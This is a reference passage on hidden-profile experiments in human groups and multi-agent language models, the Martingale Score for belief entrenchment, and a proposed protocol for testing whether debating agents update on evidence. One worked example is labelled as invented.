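Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones, although the group together had the complete profiles. One division of the facts made B look best to everyone. Another made B look best to two students and C to the other two. All the students knew their information might differ.

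| How the facts were divided | Students who preferred A before discussion | Students who preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided so that B looked best | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided so that B or C looked best | 21% | 17% | 12% |

When the facts were divided, discussion moved students slightly away from the best candidate, A. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but all seven included at least two students who had favoured A before discussion.

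The first votes predicted the outcome very well. Across all the conditions, one candidate began with the most supporters in 47 groups, and 43 of those groups (91%) chose that candidate. That rate is about the same as for juries, even though in many of these groups the complete evidence pointed elsewhere. Where the facts favoured B, 71% of groups chose B, and 75% of students still preferred B when they answered privately afterwards, so they weren't merely complying with the group.

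Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more students know it. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know has a $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

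The experiment has limits. The students handed back their sheets before the discussion, so they had to rely on memory. Candidate A was also the best only by a count of good and bad points, and a student who cared deeply about one issue could reasonably have preferred another candidate.

### Failing to share and failing to update

A group can fail a hidden profile because nobody mentions the private facts, or because members hear them and don't change their minds. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that decision quality depended only on how much private information groups discussed, which suggests that the problem is a failure to share.

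In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) had people work alone, so no one needed to share information. Each person chose among three candidates for a professorship, using three lists of facts. Some read one list, which favoured the wrong candidate, and stated a preference before receiving the other two. Only 25% of them ended up choosing the right candidate, compared with 78% of those who received all three lists together and stated no preference first.

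This is close to a direct test of what an early verdict does, because both groups had every fact in front of them when they decided. Faulmüller and colleagues explain this by proposing that people look harder for weaknesses in facts that contradict their preference, which needn't be deliberate. But each condition had fewer than 20 people, and those who stated a preference also read the lists one after the other instead of together, which may itself have given the first list more weight.

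### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people and generated the rest with GPT-4.1. Of 200 generated tasks, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share.

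In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels and supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
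- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

None of these is enough alone, but the first two rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 67%, 31 points below its score when it had all the facts. Groups of more capable models didn't reliably do better. These models are now old, and newer ones may share information more readily.

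Li and colleagues then separated sharing from updating on 18 of the tasks by making every agent include all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, unlike most of Faulmüller and colleagues' participants who had stated a preference. But in Li and colleagues' tasks, a fact such as a flooded bridge rules out an option, whereas in Faulmüller and colleagues' task, another good point about a candidate only adds to the case for that candidate. The selection of tasks also guaranteed that GPT-4.1 could solve most of them when given all the facts.

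A less drastic change worked nearly as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0%, and the two Gemini models tested reached 73% and 74%. This suggests that evidence-driven deliberation helps when group members have different information. But the procedure also required agents to criticise the leading option, so the improvement may not have come from postponing the vote.

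A correct answer to a hidden profile is good evidence that someone updated, because no agent starts with that answer. But one agent may work it out and the rest may copy that agent, so the evaluator should check when each agent switched and what it had read by then. The method also requires a task with a known correct answer. Its results may not carry over to standard debates, where every agent has the whole question from the start.

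### The Martingale Score

Many debates concern questions with no known answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for these that uses only a model's beliefs at different times. The test relies on the rule that rational agents can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. If a model's high estimates tend to rise as it reasons, and its low ones tend to fall, its starting opinion is influencing how it handles the evidence. The paper calls this entrenchment.

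Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives to "yes" before a step of reasoning, and $\Delta b$ the change during that step. Over many questions, they fit the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, $\beta_1$. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards in one step than a belief that starts at 0.3.

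For a rational agent the slope should be zero. The expected change is then zero at every starting belief, so $E[\Delta b] = 0$ and

$$E[b\,\Delta b] = E\big[b\,E[\Delta b \mid b]\big] = 0$$

The covariance of $b$ and $\Delta b$ is therefore zero, and so is the slope, which is the covariance divided by the variance of $b$. Choi and colleagues' theorem also uses martingales, but it concerns the probability of the right answer.

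He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts of real events, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself, with three prompts. When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The table averages the scores they list for each kind of question.

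| | Reasoning alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Forum posts | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He et al. conclude from a pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this conclusion for forecasts and forum posts, but not for paper acceptance. The scores are also calculated per step, and a debate turn doesn't contain the same amount of reasoning as a paragraph written alone.

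In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those near 0.04 did worse. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't establish the same link for paper acceptance.

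The score has several weaknesses as a test of updating:

- A model that never changes its belief scores exactly zero, the same as a perfectly rational one. This may flatter debate, where He and colleagues found smaller changes.
- A positive score can come from overly cautious first estimates. If a model starts at 60% on claims that are nearly always true and 40% on claims that are nearly always false, good reasoning will push these beliefs apart and produce a positive slope.
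- Errors in measuring beliefs push the score down. If the true beliefs don't change, have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and each reading adds an independent error with variance $\sigma_e^2$, the expected slope is $-\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)$. With standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.1, that is about −0.14, larger than most of the effects in the table.

He and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure beliefs. It read each step and estimated the probability, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The scores may therefore partly reflect how one-sided reasoning affects a reader's beliefs, rather than those of the model that wrote it. GPT-4o's estimates correlated well with those of two people (0.88 and 0.72), but each person rated at most 20 problems.

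### A debate that only looks persuasive

In this invented example, five agents answer 200 questions, and 600 of their 1,000 initial answers are right. They then debate for one round, and in a separate run they answer again alone.

| | Debate | Reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 320 | 120 |
| Wrong to right | 190 | 50 |
| Right to wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 40 | 30 |
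| Individual accuracy afterwards | 70% | 61% |

The debate seems to work. Nearly a third of the answers change, 20 percentage points more than in the control, and corrections outnumber new errors by about two to one.

The evaluator now collects 2,000 wrong initial answers on similar questions and shows each agent a peer with the right answer. When the peer gives a sound argument, 760 agents switch (38%), compared with 720 (36%) when the peer gives equally long text that only restates the question. Evidence sensitivity is the difference, 2 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 3 points either way if the trials are independent. The peers caused most of the extra changes, but their arguments contributed little or nothing.

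Accuracy rose because the agents followed their peers, who were usually right. A vote before the debate would also have been right on 70% of the questions. On questions where most agents start out wrong, following peers would lower accuracy.

### A protocol for evaluators

The following protocol is this reference's own proposal. It combines the tests above, and none of the studies described here ran all of them together.

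1. Ask every agent for a private initial answer and a probability for each option.
2. From that same starting point, run three conditions: reflection, peers' bare answers, and peers' answers with reasons. Run reflection twice.
3. Where agents disagree with a peer, show them the peer's answer with a sound argument, a flawed one and an empty one. Keep the length and the author's label the same.
4. After the last round, ask each agent again in private, with its earlier answers visible in half the runs.
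5. Compare the group's final answers with a vote on the initial ones.
6. If the right answers are known, count corrections as a share of wrong starts and new errors as a share of right starts. If not, calculate the Martingale Score from the agents' own probabilities.
7. If the agents will work with different information, add hidden-profile tasks, including a run where every agent has to disclose all its facts.
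8. If the model is open, force an answer before the reasoning.

To test a judge, the evaluator records its verdict on the question alone and swaps the debaters' arguments instead of the peers'.

| Test | Rival explanation | Model internals needed? | Works without known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection control | The agent would have changed anyway | No | Yes |
| Corrections and new errors | Changes don't improve accuracy | No | No |
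| Argument swap | The agent follows the answer, not the argument | No | Yes, if people can agree on which arguments are sound |
| Forced early answer | The written reasoning came after the choice | Yes, at least option probabilities | Yes |
| Private question | The agent only complied in public | No | Yes |
| First-vote prediction | Discussion only adds up the votes | No | Yes, but not for accuracy |
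| Hidden profile | The first majority won because the evidence supported it | No | No |
| Martingale Score | The starting belief drives later ones | No | Yes |

An evaluator should report updating only if evidence sensitivity is clearly above zero and agents change their answers more than they do in reflection. The quality of the updating is a separate question that depends on how agents respond to the flawed arguments and, where the answers are known, on how many errors they correct compared with how many they introduce.

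Agents that rarely change their answers should still go through the argument swap. If they switch after a sound argument but not after an empty one, they may have kept their earlier answers because their peers never gave them a good reason to change.
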